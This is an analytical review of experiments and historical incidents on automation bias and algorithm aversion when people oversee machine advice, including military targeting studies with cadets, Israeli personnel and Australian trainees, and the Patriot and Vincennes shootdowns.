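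Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes an experiment in which professional pilots also acted on a false alert. During simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, the alert system falsely announced an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots of five other indicators that could confirm a fire, but nearly all of them shut down an engine. The same pilots wrote afterwards that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. Their shutdowns are therefore hard to defend as a sensible precaution, even though a fire is much worse than a needless shutdown.

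### Choosing missiles and identifying enemies

In the early 2000s, the US Navy was designing a version of its Tomahawk cruise missile that operators could redirect in flight. Cummings and Guerlain, in *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, tested whether software should recommend which missile to send to a target that had just appeared. Sixty-four engineering students worked from a printed table of missiles and targets. In one of their two trials, the table also had icons ranking the three best candidates. Half the students had intelligence that the algorithm could not take into account, which made its ranking wrong.

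Students decided faster with the icons but were no more accurate overall, and they did worse when the recommendation was wrong than when it was right (p = 0.024). They had the kind of private information that is supposed to make a human reviewer useful, but many failed to use it.

The result is only suggestive. Each student saw just one recommendation, and the students with wrong recommendations also had an extra piece of intelligence to weigh, so their problem may have been harder. Sarter and Schroeder's 2001 experiment on pilots facing ice, which Cummings and Guerlain cite, made a cleaner comparison. Compared with pilots who had no advice, those with accurate advice did better and those with wrong advice did worse. Cummings and Guerlain decided to leave the ranking out of their next prototype, which would list the missiles that could reach the target and let the operator choose.

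Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, gave participants a graver decision with weaker evidence. Participants first saw pictures of civilians, including children, and of the devastation after a drone strike. In each of 12 rounds, they then saw eight aerial photographs for 650 milliseconds each, marked with symbols as enemy or civilian sites. One photograph reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to identify which kind of site it was. A robot gave its own verdict, the participant answered again, and then the participant chose whether to fire a missile. The robot's verdict was random, and it contradicted the participant in half of the rounds regardless of who was right. Participants never learned the correct answers.

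| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 students | 423 American adults online |
| Identifications reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Accuracy of first answers | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

When the robot agreed, people almost always kept their answer, so the loss of accuracy over all 12 rounds was about half as large as it appears from the table. The robot's appearance mattered little. A life-sized robot in the room was no more persuasive than one on a screen, and people still reversed their answers in 65% of cases when a faceless machine gave its verdicts in a text box.

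Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust. The robot's advice was random, so any trust in it was too much, but the participants had no good way to know that. The robot had told them that it could process such images, but also that it could be wrong. In the second experiment, participants rated it as more capable at the task than themselves, so deferring to it was consistent with their beliefs. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that participants might have inferred from its frequent disagreement that it was faulty, but that inference would have been shaky. Someone who is right 72% of the time, paired with a machine that is right 90% of the time and makes independent mistakes, should expect to agree with it in about 8 rounds out of 12. By chance, they would agree in 6 or fewer rounds about one time in six.

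The experiment is good evidence that unsure people will defer to an untested machine on a lethal decision when they have only their memory to check its advice against. It is much weaker evidence about an officer who can look at the photograph again or who has seen the software fail. The experiment also did not compare the machine with a human adviser, and people might have deferred just as readily to a confident colleague.

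Participants were also selective about when they deferred. Those who kept their first answer had rated their confidence in it at 66 out of 100 on average, compared with 49 for those who reversed it. Participants were less willing to abandon a judgment that a site was civilian than one that it was hostile.

### What raises and lowers reliance

Researchers have found automation bias in many fields but have studied it comparatively little in healthcare. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) summarise two reviews of the medical evidence. Goddard and colleagues (2012) found that clinicians gave up a correct judgment for wrong computer advice at a rate of 6 to 11%. Lyell and Coiera (2017) reported that wrong advice made an incorrect clinical decision 26% more likely. If that is a relative increase, it would raise an error rate of 20% to about 25%. Wrong advice does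 harm in these studies, but most clinicians do not approve it automatically.

People reasonably rely more on a system they believe to be accurate. In both of Holbrook and colleagues' experiments, participants who thought the robot more intelligent reversed their decisions more often. Lancaster University's *Why relying on AI may lead to poor decision making* describes a later experiment in which people tried to tell real faces from synthetic ones. The results suggest that a favourable view of AI in general may also put people at higher risk of poor decisions. An officer's opinion of AI is a poor guide to whether a particular target folder is correct.

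Early researchers mostly attributed automation bias to workload. Students in the flight simulator, for example, had to turn from the joystick to check the gauges. Cummings and Mitchell found that people controlling several simulated drones used much the same strategies at every level of automated support, as long as their workload was low. But later studies found automation bias in people with only one task. Lyell and colleagues suggest that difficulty verifying the machine's answer may by itself cause the bias. That would explain why Holbrook's participants reversed their judgments so often even though they had no other task. It would also mean that relieving analysts of other duties helps little if they cannot examine the evidence behind a recommendation.

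Experience seems to protect people somewhat against automation bias. In a 2005 study by Dreiseitl and Binder, less experienced physicians were more likely to change a diagnosis when the software disagreed. Rosbach and colleagues found the same tendency among pathologists, but they warn that experts who resist a machine's advice will also resist it when it is right. Interfaces contribute to automation bias even in highly trained users such as pilots, according to CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*.

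Alberdi and colleagues objected in 2009 to the term "over-reliance" because it suggests that the user trusts the machine too much, and so encourages more training as the cure, when several mechanisms can produce the same error. The flight-simulator students, for example, followed the machine even though they underestimated its reliability.

### Does time pressure increase reliance?

Time pressure would be expected to make people more likely to accept automated advice, though the experimental results are less clear-cut. Checking the advice takes effort, while accepting it is quick. *Stress and Motivation on Reliance Decisions With Automation* (2023) also explains that stress can push people from deliberate to intuitive decisions.

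In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues had people match missiles to missions. Participants could press a button to get an acceptable but usually imperfect plan. The analysis covered 16 people, mostly students. One scenario gave them a comfortable five minutes. In the other, new orders reversed the priorities after three and a half minutes and left 90 seconds to replan. The odds of using the automation doubled under pressure (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 3.42), and the quality of the plans did not fall measurably. However, several participants said afterwards that they should have used the automation after the change but had been under too much pressure to think of it. The best plan under pressure came from someone who used the automation and then changed the assignment of two missiles.

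Rice and Keller reported in 2009 that time pressure could improve results. According to *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits*, a follow-up to their work, people with plenty of time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone, while people in a hurry complied with it and did as well as the aid or better. The follow-up found this benefit only when targets were hard to find.

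Rieger and Manzey reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids* (2022). Their participants looked for forbidden items in X-ray images of luggage, with either 4.5 or 9 seconds per image. Some had a highly reliable aid, some a less reliable one, and some none. Time pressure never improved overall performance, and people with an aid mostly did worse than the aid alone. An aid reduced the harm from time pressure only when its advice came after the person's own assessment. Rosbach and colleagues cite this work as a case in which people relied less on automation when time was short.

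In an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, 28 pathology experts, 25 of them pathologists, estimated what percentage of the cells in a tissue image were tumour cells. Each expert judged 20 images alone and then, at least two weeks later, judged the same 20 with a program's estimate on the screen. A 10-second countdown ran for half of the images. The program was very accurate on about half of the 20 images and made substantial errors on the rest.

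To measure reliance, Rosbach and colleagues compared the expert's first estimate (I), the program's advice (A) and the expert's final estimate (F):

reliance = |F − I| / (|F − A| + |F − I|)

Suppose a pathologist first estimates 20%, the program estimates 40%, and the pathologist settles on 30%. The final estimate has moved 10 points and is still 10 points from the advice, so reliance is 10 / (10 + 10) = 0.5. Ignoring the advice gives 0 and adopting it gives 1. Average reliance was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a small but probably real difference (p = 0.017).

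Time pressure did not make outright reversals more common. Rosbach and colleagues counted a reversal when an expert's first estimate was on the correct side of 25%, a threshold that matters for DNA testing, but the final estimate was on the wrong side, as the program's was. This happened in 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%), 19 with the countdown and 19 without it. In those cases, the final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues take this to mean that pressure made the bias more severe, but with 19 cases in each condition and a wide scatter in both, the difference could easily be chance. Overall, the program still reduced the average error, from 13.6 points to 11.7 without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

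This 7% for pathologists is not directly comparable with Holbrook's 58% for students, because Holbrook's figure counts only rounds in which the machine disagreed. The 7% is a share of all 560 assessments, including those where the program was right and those where the expert had been wrong from the start. If the program could have misled someone in only 150 of them, the rate would be 25%. On the other hand, nobody repeated the task without the program, so in some of the 38 cases the expert might have changed their mind anyway.

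### What might reconcile the results

The studies disagree partly because some counted requests for a draft plan, some counted accepted verdicts, and others measured small shifts in an estimate. A deadline may not affect all of these in the same way. Acceptance also doesn't show how carefully someone looked first. Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey measured this in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* by having people uncover an X-ray image with the mouse, which recorded how much of it they had seen before they decided. Software for reviewing military targets could similarly record which sources a reviewer opened.

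The aid's accuracy matters more. Suppose an aid gives yes-or-no advice. An unhurried reviewer catches half of its wrong answers but also overrules a tenth of its right ones, while a hurried reviewer accepts everything. If the aid is right 95 times in 100, the unhurried reviewer makes 12 wrong decisions and the hurried one makes 5. If it is right only 60 times in 100, the unhurried reviewer makes 26 wrong decisions and the hurried one makes 40. The two do equally well when the aid is right about 83% of the time, so haste reduces errors only when the aid is more accurate than that. Rice and Keller's finding concerns a highly reliable aid, so it can't be assumed to hold for a system whose reliability is unknown.

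The value of advice under time pressure also depends on how hard the target is to see. Even a hurried person can spot an obvious target without advice, but when the target is hard to see, the machine's answer may be more useful than a few seconds of looking. The timing of the advice may also explain part of Rieger and Manzey's result. Someone who sees the advice first has to read it, inspect the bag and compare the two within 4.5 seconds, while someone who has already formed a view can use the advice to catch a mistake.

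On balance, the evidence suggests that deadlines often make people rely somewhat more on a machine, though the size of the effect varies considerably by task. The effect could be worse in a military crisis than the averages imply, because that is when a system is most likely to encounter conditions unlike those its developers tested, as Maven did in Ukraine. Officers might then defer to the system more just as it becomes less accurate. This is an inference from separate findings, since none of these experiments varied time pressure and system accuracy together in crisis-like conditions.

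### Stakes, rank, fatigue and months of use

Holbrook and colleagues paid their online participants $4.50, and Boussemart and colleagues offered $10 and a chance at a $60 gift certificate. No lives depended on the participants' decisions in either experiment. Real stakes might make people more careful, but they would also bring the fear of blame, which can push an officer towards either approval or refusal. Holbrook and colleagues concede that their task was not particularly stressful and did not resemble real military procedures.

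The participants also had no superior to contradict and no promotion to lose, so the earlier formula's personal penalty for overruling the machine was close to zero. The results are more worrying in one respect, because people followed bad advice even without that penalty. But the experiments provide no evidence about officers who know a recommendation is wrong and sign anyway.

The experiments also rarely test tired operators, and a rested student is a poor stand-in for an analyst at the end of a 12-hour night shift. Military drone missions are often monotonous, and operators become tired, bored and distractible (Wohleber, 2019). In one simulated targeting task that Wohleber describes, people became worse at noticing threat warnings in little more than half an hour. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids in States of Sleep Loss*, by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, is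 one of the few studies of decision aids used by sleep-deprived operators.

Hardly any of these experiments last long enough to show the effects of habit. *Retention of a time pressure heuristic in a target identification task* tested 72 students over two sessions to see whether compliance learned under time pressure carries over. An analyst may use the same software for a year. Long use could make the analyst complacent, or teach the analyst where the software tends to go wrong.

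Experimenters also have to make automated aids fail often so that there are enough errors to study. The flight-simulator aid failed at 12 events in 100. With a system that errs 2% of the time, an analyst would have to review about 2,500 recommendations to encounter 50 errors. These experiments don't show whether a person who has approved 49 good recommendations in a row still checks the fiftieth properly.

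## Experiments with cadets, officers and soldiers

Military training could make people more or less willing to follow a machine. Soldiers learn to rely on equipment and to decide quickly, which might make them defer, but they also learn how equipment fails, and some now take classes on AI. Most experiments with military personnel have found less deference than critics of military AI expected, and some of the researchers conclude that the worry about automation bias is exaggerated or premature. The results are a useful corrective, but several depend on what the researchers counted as bias or aversion.

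### Changing an answer on a machine's advice

The best-known military experiment took its task from a survey of civilians. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) recruited 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Respondents decided whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own military or to an adversary's. They first practised on five aircraft with no time limit and learned after each one whether they were right. They then completed ten real rounds, with 10 seconds for each of the easier pictures and 7 seconds for each of the harder ones, which hid more of the aircraft.

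In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then offered a verdict, and the respondent could keep their first answer or change it. The survey described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained for the task or as still in testing. The verdict was randomly correct or incorrect.

People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. Their response to the AI varied with their background in AI, which Horowitz and Kahn measured with an index of knowledge, familiarity and experience. The estimated chance of switching was 20% for people at the bottom of the index, rose to a peak of 25%, and fell to 16% at the top. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge of a subject overrate their grasp of it. They argue that people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, those who know a little trust it too much, and those who know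 a lot can tell when to doubt it.

The falling half of the curve depends on few respondents. Three quarters of all respondents scored below about 0.31 on an index that runs from 0 to 1, and only 25 answered both quiz questions about AI correctly. The curve shows how often people switched, whether the advice was right or wrong, so a lower rate could mean that they resisted bad advice or ignored good advice. Another result favours the explanation that they resisted bad advice, at least for people who had done badly in practice. When those with little AI background switched between a right and a wrong answer, they ended up right about half the time, compared with nearly 70% for those with the most background.

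A more basic difficulty is that respondents identified an average of only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft correctly, when guessing would have given 2.5. For someone who is more or less guessing, it is hardly a bias to follow an adviser that has reportedly been tested extensively. Respondents seem to have understood this, as those who got every practice aircraft right changed their answer on the AI's advice in 18% of rounds, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right. Switching was also about 3 percentage points more common in the harder rounds, but these combined a shorter deadline with a worse picture, so the effect of the deadline alone is unclear.

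In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 West Point cadets in May 2025. They recruited the cadets by emailing 529 students on a compulsory international relations course and offering a tiny amount of course credit. Because every cadet takes the course, the invitation did not favour those interested in technology, though fewer than half accepted it. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who had attended university and were no older than 25.

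To measure automation bias, they used only the easier rounds, in which a respondent could check the AI's answer against the picture.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 236 | 702 |
| Average accuracy in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong AI answer | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Counted as rejecting a correct AI answer | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
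| Estimated rate of following wrong advice, in wrong-advice rounds only | 8.3% | 18.2% |

Cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as civilians, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The two groups rejected correct advice at almost the same rate. Kahn and colleagues had predicted that cadets would also show less aversion, and they acknowledge that this result counts against their prediction.

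### What the percentages count

The table gives two rates for following wrong advice because the calculations have different denominators. The totals of 516 and 1,592 rounds are what one would expect if they include every easier round with AI advice. The advice was correct in about half of those rounds, so nobody could have followed wrong advice in them. Removing them leaves roughly 258 rounds for the cadets, and 20 out of 258 is 7.8%. For the civilians, 143 out of 796 is 18%. Kahn and colleagues' statistical model used only wrong-advice rounds and adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, which gave 8.3% and 18.2%. The higher rates are the better guide to how often people follow the AI when it is wrong.

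Even these include rounds in which the respondent had already chosen the wrong answer and the AI agreed, so the respondent had no correct answer to give up. Civilians probably made more of these initial mistakes, so leaving those rounds out would widen the gap between the groups. On this measure, the cadets may have done better than the published figures suggest.

The figures for algorithm aversion have a more serious problem. Kahn and colleagues counted people as following the AI only if they switched to its answer. A cadet who correctly identifies an enemy aircraft, gets the same answer from the AI and keeps it has not rejected any advice, but the totals make sense only if most such cases count as rejections of correct advice. Cadets received correct advice in about 258 rounds, and the paper counts 229 rejections, which would mean that they refused nearly nine in ten correct recommendations.

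If cadets' first answers were right 77% of the time, as they were during practice, the cadet and the AI would have agreed in about 199 of the 258 rounds with correct advice. In the other 59 or so, the AI could have corrected a mistake, and the cadets would have stuck to the mistake in about 30 of them. These estimates are rough, because cadets may have been more or less accurate in the timed rounds. Still, real refusals must be far rarer than 44.4% of all rounds with AI advice.

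This undermines two of the paper's conclusions. Kahn and colleagues report that aversion was significantly more common than automation bias in both groups, but much of what they call aversion appears to be agreement between people and the machine. They also report that the groups were equally averse. But if civilians were initially right less often, they had fewer of these harmless agreements, so a similar total would include more real refusals. The cadets may then also have been better than civilians at accepting good advice.

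Kahn and colleagues acknowledge the related limitation that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer. A cadet who never changed an answer for anyone would score as having no automation bias and the highest possible algorithm aversion, even without having considered the AI's advice.

Some of the cadets' resistance looks like a general reluctance to change their minds. They switched at nearly the same rate for a human analyst (6.1%) as for an AI (6.5%). Their reluctance was sensible, since they had identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, but it reflects their skill at the task more than their attitude to machines. An officer judging whether a man in a house is a fighter may have no comparable skill to rely on.

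The gap between cadets and civilians remained after the statistical model adjusted for practice scores, but five practice aircraft are a crude measure of skill. The civilians' accuracy was also near chance, so some may have been barely trying. Someone who clicks at random both before and after the advice will appear to follow wrong advice in a quarter of the rounds that contain it. The number of such clicks is unknown, but a few hundred could make civilians who were only bored look gullible.

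The cadets' response to the adviser's description is the best evidence that they were using judgment. They switched in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser had reportedly undergone extensive testing and in 4.6% when it was still in testing. The matched civilians switched at nearly the same rate in both cases (11.7% and 11.4%). The overall switching rates in the paper's summary tables are about twice as high as those it uses for these comparisons, so the contrast between the groups is more informative than the exact levels.

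The cadets were right to care about testing, but it did not help them in this experiment. The correctness of each verdict was random, so the adviser described as extensively tested was no more accurate than the one described as untested. When people use a description to decide how much to rely on a system, their judgment depends on the description being accurate, and in a working headquarters it may come from the company that sold the system.

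### Did military education make the difference?

Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's teaching may explain the result. Every cadet there learns something about working with AI, and the cadets scored 0.41 on the AI background index, compared with 0.25 for the civilians. The cadets were also both more excited about AI and more worried about its dangers than the civilians were. Civilians who thought AI more accurate than humans outnumbered those who disagreed by 26.6 percentage points, whereas among cadets those who disagreed were ahead by 6.9 points.

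Kahn and colleagues accept that the experiment can't show that the teaching produced the behaviour. In their model, neither AI background nor trust in AI predicted who would follow wrong advice. Their linear estimate could miss a curve like the one Horowitz and Kahn found, but it doesn't support the idea that people overcome automation bias through learning. West Point also selects its students. Of the cadets, 72% were male and 59% were studying science or engineering, compared with 43% and 36% of the civilians. All the cadets had chosen a military career.

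The survey dates further weaken the comparison. The civilians took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had come into everyday use. By then, a typical 22-year-old might well have seen an AI give a fluent but completely wrong answer. Kahn and colleagues reply that the aircraft task does not depend on knowledge of technology and that the average person still knew little about AI in 2025, but they concede that some of the cadets' higher AI scores undoubtedly reflect greater exposure to the tools since 2022. If that exposure also taught people to doubt machines, a civilian sample from 2025 might have looked more like the cadets. Repeating the survey with civilians would settle this fairly cheaply.

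### Civilian harm and the source of the advice

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), which Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July, tested Israeli personnel on a task much closer to the work of a targeting cell. They built a close replica of a real decision-support system for targeting and ran two experiments with a total of 2,015 military personnel, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants assessed intelligence on possible targets from either the AI or human analysts. The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* presents the question as whether people would defer more to the AI because it seems objective, or less because of its limits and doubts about accountability.

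Shereshevsky reports that participants approved strikes less readily when the information came from an AI system than when it came from human intelligence officers, especially when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. In the second experiment, the system gave more detail about the sources behind a recommendation, and this gap disappeared. The abstract says more cautiously that such detail reduced aversion to the system. Shereshevsky says the team found no evidence of automation bias, but warns that this is a single study with clear limits.

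The sample is impressive, and the finding rules out the simple idea that soldiers trust a recommendation more because a computer made it. But approval rates don't show whether people approved the right strikes.

Suppose a headquarters considers 100 proposed strikes, 20 of which are mistakes. When human analysts propose the strikes, officers approve 90, including 16 of the mistakes. When an AI proposes the same strikes, officers approve 80, including 14 of the mistakes. Researchers comparing the two would find algorithm aversion, because the officers are more sceptical of the AI than of their colleagues, but the officers still approve 70% of the AI's mistakes.

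The study found "no automation bias" only in the sense that people did not favour the machine over a human analyst. They may still have relied on the machine more than its accuracy warranted, particularly if they already approve most of what human analysts send them.

Participants' aversion to the machine was likewise justified if the human analysts were more accurate. If the two were equally accurate, the aversion was unjustified, though it may still have prevented some bad strikes. Heavy expected collateral damage is a good reason to demand stronger evidence for any strike, but it justifies treating the machine differently only if the machine is more likely to be wrong or its errors are harder to detect.

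More source detail could have improved these decisions or merely made people more comfortable with them. In the example, suppose officers see the sources behind the AI's proposals and their approvals rise from 80 to 90. If all 10 additional strikes are sound, the officers are better at telling good proposals from bad ones. If 2 of the 10 are mistakes, they approve 16 mistakes in total, as many as they did for the human analysts. The gap in approvals closes in both cases. According to the abstract, the added information also promoted more thoughtful evaluation, but a higher approval rate can't establish this. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which some kinds of explanation increased misplaced trust, especially among people who knew little about AI.

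A reader of the paper who commented on the Schneier blog reported that men, political conservatives and people who felt more vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes. If that summary is right, the approval rate partly reflects how willing people are to strike, whatever the quality of the intelligence.

Senior American officers also put great weight on civilian harm when asked what would make them trust a military AI. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. The officers imagined a large war against a peer adversary in which the US Army adopts a new AI-enabled technology. Each rated nine scenarios in a conjoint experiment, which varies the features of the scenarios at random to estimate how much each feature affects the rating. The nine features included the technology's purpose, precision and autonomy,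 the number of civilians killed and the number of soldiers saved.

Lushenko converted the officers' five-point ratings to a scale from 0 (strong distrust) to 1 (strong trust). Civilian deaths had by far the largest effect on trust. Increasing them from the lowest level to the highest reduced trust by 0.31, more than a full step on the original scale. The highest precision raised trust by 0.11 compared with the lowest, and international regulation raised it by 0.09 compared with none. Full autonomy lowered it by 0.09 compared with an arrangement that left humans some control, which the officers also preferred to a manually operated system. Whether China or Russia had the same technology made no measurable difference.

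*Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024) describes the officers as questioning the merits of teaming up with machines. Many of their written comments fit that description, and one officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is." Their average ratings were milder, at around 0.65, somewhat above the neutral midpoint.

The survey is evidence of which kinds of system officers say they would trust, which matters for whether they will accept new technology, but it is poor evidence about passive approval. No officer in the study received a recommendation, so none could accept a wrong one or reject a right one. The scenarios also stated how many civilians had died, whereas an officer approving a strike has only an estimate, which the same software may have helped to produce. Lushenko acknowledges that the survey did not recreate the anxiety and lack of sleep of a real crisis. Under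 those conditions, an officer who sincerely insisted on human oversight in a classroom may still approve recommendations without checking them.

### Labels on a gunner's screen

Australian researchers tested 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy on decisions to shoot. The trainees acted as the gunner of a remotely controlled weapon protecting colleagues 500 metres away. Each trainee watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds, in which a stranger appeared carrying a weapon or a harmless object, and could fire by clicking a mouse. Some clips had text labels like those produced by image-recognition software, some of which were wrong.

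Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues report in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* that the labels made no statistically detectable difference to whether trainees decided correctly. Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues give a fuller account in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*. The first 54 participants watched clear footage. When the labels had no effect, the researchers suspected that people could see too well to need them, so they darkened and blurred the clips for the other 27 participants. They again found no effect.

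The trainees had good reasons to ignore the labels. The researchers had warned them at the start that labels could be wrong. Wrong labels were also about as common as correct ones, so attentive trainees would have learned that the labels were useless. Many trainees said they stopped trusting the AI after its first mistake. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues recommend that future experiments use an AI that is right about 80% of the time. So far, the result shows only that trainees will disregard a bad system after a warning.

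The experiment was also too small to show that labels have no effect. In the first set of clips in the blurred round, a trainee who would normally decide correctly 70% of the time could have been right anywhere from about 60% to 83% of the time with a correct label, given the uncertainty in the estimate. A change to either extreme would matter a great deal to the person being targeted. Dobos and colleagues caution against concluding that such labels would have no effect on a real battlefield.

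The researchers suggest that trainees relied on their own eyes because the scenes were straightforward. That explanation fits some of the clips better than others. In one set, the stranger carried either a rifle or an oddly shaped camera. According to the researchers' model, when a man in military clothing carried the rifle and the label was wrong, trainees correctly decided to shoot 94% of the time in clear footage. When the same man carried the camera, they correctly held their fire only 32% of the time in clear footage and 20% in blurred footage.

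Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues interpret another set of figures as showing that trainees hesitated to shoot, but the camera clips are hard to reconcile with this. Trainees reported high confidence whether they were right or wrong, and their confidence was higher in the blurred round than in the clear one. Soldiers who ignore a machine may therefore be confidently making their own mistake rather than exercising good independent judgment, and a better AI might have prevented some of the shots in this experiment.

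Many trainees said the labels had affected their decisions, but the analysis did not detect an effect. In the blurred round, 45% said that wrong labels had affected their decisions negatively, and 38% said that correct labels had helped. Either the labels' influence was too small or inconsistent to detect with 27 people, or the trainees were reporting their impressions of the labels rather than the labels' actual effect. Several also complained that the clips were slow and gave them no sense of urgency. They had 20 seconds to watch one person approach, so they had little need for a machine's help.

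### Are fears of automation bias overblown?

Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues conclude that some of the ethical concern about image-recognition AI in battle is unwarranted or at least premature, and they say much the same about the optimism. Shereshevsky argues that legal and ethical scholars have repeated the claim that humans will rubber-stamp AI targets so often that it risks becoming conventional wisdom, though they offer no evidence for it and pay little attention to research on algorithm aversion.

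If putting a person in front of an AI were enough to produce deference, the effect should have been stronger in these experiments. The Israeli participants preferred human advice, the cadets mostly kept their own answers, and the Australian trainees showed no measurable response to the labels. These results count against the claim that soldiers defer to computers by nature.

But these experiments, like most of the civilian ones, were too short to show the effects of habit. The cadets' survey took a median of 12 minutes, and a typical cadet got wrong AI advice in about one easier round. The machines in the aircraft and video experiments were also wrong about half the time. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera which found that people make more automation-bias errors with an aid that is consistently accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. If that holds for soldiers, an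 aid that is wrong half the time will make them look more vigilant than they would be with one that is seldom wrong.

The aircraft task also protected respondents' independence by making them commit to an answer before they saw the advice. Many targeting systems lack this protection, and when one nominates a target, the officer may first learn of the building from an output that labels it a rocket store. The officer then has no earlier answer to stick to, and the confidence that kept the cadets from switching may instead make the officer more likely to accept the label.

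The experiments, which used ten aircraft or a dozen video clips, also did not recreate a shift in which nominations arrive faster than reviewers can examine them. An experiment that gives participants enough time for every case can't detect wrong approvals caused by overload alone, however sceptical the participants are.

None of these studies tested omission errors properly. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge this about their own design, which always asked respondents to identify an aircraft, so they never had to notice one unprompted. The Australian clips without labels come closest, but a trainee could hardly overlook a stranger walking into an otherwise quiet scene. We don't know how soldiers would do in a test like the flight simulator, where students missed many of the events that their aid failed to announce. An officer who distrusts everything a system recommends could still fail to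 ask about the clinic missing from its output.

Command pressure is perhaps the most important omission. No participant had a superior waiting for the answer or a daily number of targets to reach. Kahn and colleagues recognise that standing procedures could instruct personnel to trust an AI more than its accuracy warrants, but they would attribute the resulting errors to senior decisions rather than the operator's automation bias. That distinction is reasonable, so passive approval could be common in the units cadets later join even if the cadets show little automation bias.

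As in the civilian experiments, nothing real was at stake, and participants who know that researchers are watching may be more careful than usual. So we can't tell from these studies whether soldiers in a working headquarters would defer more or less than soldiers in an experiment. In a more informative test, researchers would give working staff a mostly reliable system for several months, include some training cases with wrong nominations or missing alerts, and record which sources the staff opened before they approved. They would also vary what the commander had told the staff about the day's targets.

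## Accident inquiries and false alarms before modern AI

Unlike the participants in the experiments, crews in real accidents had lives to protect, superiors to answer to and equipment they used every day. In 2003, American crews operating Patriot missiles shot down friendly aircraft that their software had misidentified. In 1988, the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an airliner although their computers had tracked it correctly. Officers at the American warning centre NORAD disbelieved false warnings of nuclear attack in 1979 and 1980, as did Stanislav Petrov in the Soviet Union in 1983.

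### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot air-defence system tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptors at them. The Washington think tank CNAS (2017) recounts that Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18 during the invasion of Iraq, killing three airmen. In a third incident, an American pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site and attacked it.

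The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, reviewed the incidents. Its full report is secret and the public summary gives no times, so we don't know how many seconds either crew had. According to the summary, the software classified one aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the other as a ballistic missile. The friend-or-foe equipment, which sends a coded radio signal that friendly aircraft should answer automatically, performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. Batteries were also poorly connected to other radars that might have corrected the mistake.

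According to CSET, the Patriot was in a semi-automatic mode in some of the incidents. In this mode, the software identifies and ranks threats, but a person must order the shot. In those incidents, a person ordered a shot at an aircraft that the software had misidentified. MIT Technology Review says that the computers' conclusions appear as icons on a screen at the control station. A crew member could compare the track's speed and position with those of a missile, but doing that quickly takes practice. In a July 2003 briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army admitted that Patriot officers had trained mainly on ballistic missiles for 12 years and that some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had atrophied. The Defense Science Board adds that the Army had trained operators to trust the software.

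That trust suited a heavy missile attack, in which people would be too slow. But in the Iraq war, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, while Iraq fired only nine ballistic missiles at areas that the Patriots were defending. The batteries engaged all nine missiles and two friendly aircraft. Two of their 11 engagements, or 18%, were thus against their own side, the same share that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory reports, even though they fired at only about one friendly sortie in 20,500. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and the batteries had made the same two mistakes, the share would have been about 0.2%.

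The software could have been equally accurate in both wars, but an operator who saw a missile icon in 2003 had much more reason to doubt it. (The figure of one in 20,500 also flatters the system, since many sorties never came near a battery.)

The Defense Science Board proposed giving operators more involvement and control. That is reasonable, but if a person had already confirmed a shot at a mislabelled aircraft, another confirmation step would add little. Operators would also need better information and the skill to use it.

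### USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

The *Vincennes* was a cruiser equipped with Aegis, a combat system that combines radar tracks with other data and displays them to the crew. On 3 July 1988, the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airport. About seven minutes later, the ship's missiles destroyed the Airbus, killing all 290 people on board.

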